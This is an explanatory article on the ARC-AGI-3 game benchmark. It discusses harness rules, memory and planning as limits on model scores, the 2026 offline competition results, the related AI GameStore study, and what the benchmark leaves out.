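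Astra did something like this without a harness that prompted it to. ARC Prize reports that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the game and plan its actions. This describes what Astra wrote, and a model's notes do not always determine its moves. However, the comparison between harnesses shows that Astra plays much worse when it loses its earlier reasoning, so that reasoning must affect its later moves. Showing that it plans with those rules in particular would take a more careful experiment, such as changing one rule in its notes.

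### Whose success is it?

The foundation originally wanted no harness in its official tests, arguing that a general intelligence shouldn't need outside help with each new task. It had good evidence that some harnesses do not generalise. A team at Duke University built a harness around three public games. The harness let a model run Python code to search and process the record of its past moves, and the model solved all three games in about as many actions as people needed.

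The foundation then tried the harness on public games that the team had not used. On a variant of a game called tr87, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on bp35, Opus scored 0% with and without it. Such a harness can therefore help with a game its designers did not have in mind, but not reliably. Only two of 14 people completed bp35, so it may simply be a harder game.

OpenAI raised a different objection after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The official test discarded the model's reasoning after every action, but OpenAI's customers can keep it. OpenAI measured 38.3% with two general settings, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises older material. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and designed the test, would allow settings that any customer can use and that nobody developed for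 ARC-AGI-3, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. He accepted that different companies' settings may not be equally good, provided ARC Prize reports them clearly along with the cost.

This distinction is sensible because a provider adapter contains no knowledge of the games, and the reasoning it keeps is the model's own. Nobody would test a person's ability to learn a game by making them forget their thoughts after each move. But if a harness contains hints about how ARC-AGI-3 games usually work, some of the understanding comes from its designers. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models under equal conditions, but its lower scores are a poor estimate of what the models can do.

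TNW points out that the most widely shared comparison, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, mixed the two set-ups. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. With earlier reasoning kept, Sol scored 38.3% and Astra 99.9%.

A model can also get help through training, which rules about harnesses can't prevent. A developer could generate thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier tests, intentionally or not. Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, correctly matched numbers to colours in an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, although its instructions hadn't mentioned the test or the colours. The foundation tries to limit the advantage by making the private games different from the public ones, but training on similar games could still teach a model useful habits, such as testing every key first. People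 who have played many video games have the same advantage, but few have played thousands designed to resemble the test.

### Seeing, remembering or planning

A low score doesn't show which ability a player lacks. A model might fail because it can't make sense of a grid of 4,096 cells, forgets what it has learned, never works out the rules, or can't find a plan. Each explanation suggests a different remedy, and researchers have disagreed about whether the main obstacle was perception or planning.

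The foundation argues that perception was not the limit, because Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on the variant of tr87 with the Duke harness, which did not change the format of the pictures. This argument is weaker than it looks because the harness let the model run code, and a few lines of code can compare two pictures and list every cell that changed. So the harness may have helped the model with perception as well as memory and planning.

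The models' written reasoning is more direct evidence. Opus 4.7 must have seen the effects of the two keys in cd82 correctly, because it knew early on what they did. It then failed to connect them. But in cn04 it followed a progress bar that did not exist, which may have been a mistake in perception, a mistaken idea about the game, or both.

Memory also affects scores a good deal. Keeping its reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score about fivefold on the same kind of picture. OpenAI ran the second test itself, so part of the difference may have other causes, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra, Argon and Fable all show the same pattern. Long games strain memory heavily because a hundred pictures contain 409,600 cells, and a model that tries to keep them all soon runs out of space.

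This evidence suggests that the early models often saw enough to make progress, and that some could plan well when they had the rules. They most often failed when they had to turn observations into a lasting model of the game. To settle this, a researcher would have to help the models with one ability at a time. A correct description of each picture would remove the problem of perception, and a correct list of the rules and the goal would leave only planning. If scores rose mainly when the models were given the rules and the goal, perception could not have been the main obstacle.

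### The offline competition

The foundation's annual competition instead uses the fully private games to test systems that teams prepare specially for ARC-AGI-3. The winning systems are open source and can run offline, so they don't use the large commercial models.

ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on 4 December. Tufa Labs, where StochasticGoose's developer works, won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, according to Faisal. The runners-up were Yi-Chia Chen and the Fields Model Initiative, a non-profit project in Vienna. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (Gerer, 2026), their press release, puts them 1.40 points behind the winner and 11.86 points ahead of NVIDIA's team, which makes their score 71.16% and NVIDIA's 59.30%. A total of 4,923 teams took part, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

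The winning score is slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% with the standard harness, but the games were different and Tufa Labs built its system for this kind of game, so the scores don't show which is the better general player. The result does show that a system no longer needs one of the largest models to play unfamiliar games fairly efficiently, at least when its designers know what sort of game to expect.

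The competition also rewarded research papers. Alexis Fox, who had worked on the Duke harness, won first place with colleagues for a method that lets a model use code to search the complete record of its observations and actions. Like the provider adapters, this method mainly improves the player's memory.

### Games made for people

ARC-AGI-3 deliberately avoids resembling existing games, whereas *AI GameStore* (2026), by Lance Ying and colleagues, draws on them. They argue that a general intelligence should be able to learn any game that people design for other people, as quickly as people do. They used language models, with human supervision, to produce 100 games based on popular titles from Apple's App Store and the gaming platform Steam.

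They also rated, from 0 to 5, how much each game requires several abilities, including planning. A game that a player can win by tapping whatever appears would score near 0 for planning, and one in which an early move can ruin the ending would score near 5. These ratings help researchers separate the abilities by comparing a model's results across games that need more or less planning.

Seven leading models played short sessions of each game. The best scored less than 10% of the human average on most games, and the models had particular trouble with games that required memory, planning or learning how the game world works. The ratings can't fully separate these three demands, because a game that needs a long plan often needs a good memory too.

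These results date from early 2026, when the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was also below 1%, so they don't describe the models of late 2026. Progress on one test may not carry over fully to the other, because popular games reward knowledge of gaming conventions, such as collecting coins, and many require quick reactions. ARC-AGI-3 excludes both to focus on reasoning. A person playing a new phone game uses conventions, quick reactions and reasoning together.

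### Opponents, time and money

ARC-AGI-3's largest omission is a capable opponent. Some objects in its games may pursue goals, but to the player they are part of the rules. Once the player has learned how a pursuer moves, it can predict the pursuer as reliably as a falling block. An opponent that studies the player is much harder to model because its behaviour changes as it learns, so a model that was perfect after three levels may no longer fit. A perfect score is therefore little evidence of skill at bluffing, forcing moves, commitment or any other way of controlling what someone else does.

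The foundation also designed the games to take a person about 20 minutes at most, and the player can think for as long as it likes before each move. Some games have an undo key, which makes experiments safer than in Sokoban or ordinary life. The player has to discover the goal, but every game has one, and reaching it ends the level. An agent in a more open situation may have to decide whether a goal is worth pursuing at all.

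The score also leaves out cost. Astra needed fewer moves than most people, but its run with the adapter at high effort cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. The foundation paid its human testers about $130 for a session in which they completed around nine games, plus $5 for each success, or roughly $20 a game.

The foundation is preparing a successor, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether a system can come up with new ideas instead of applying ones it already has.
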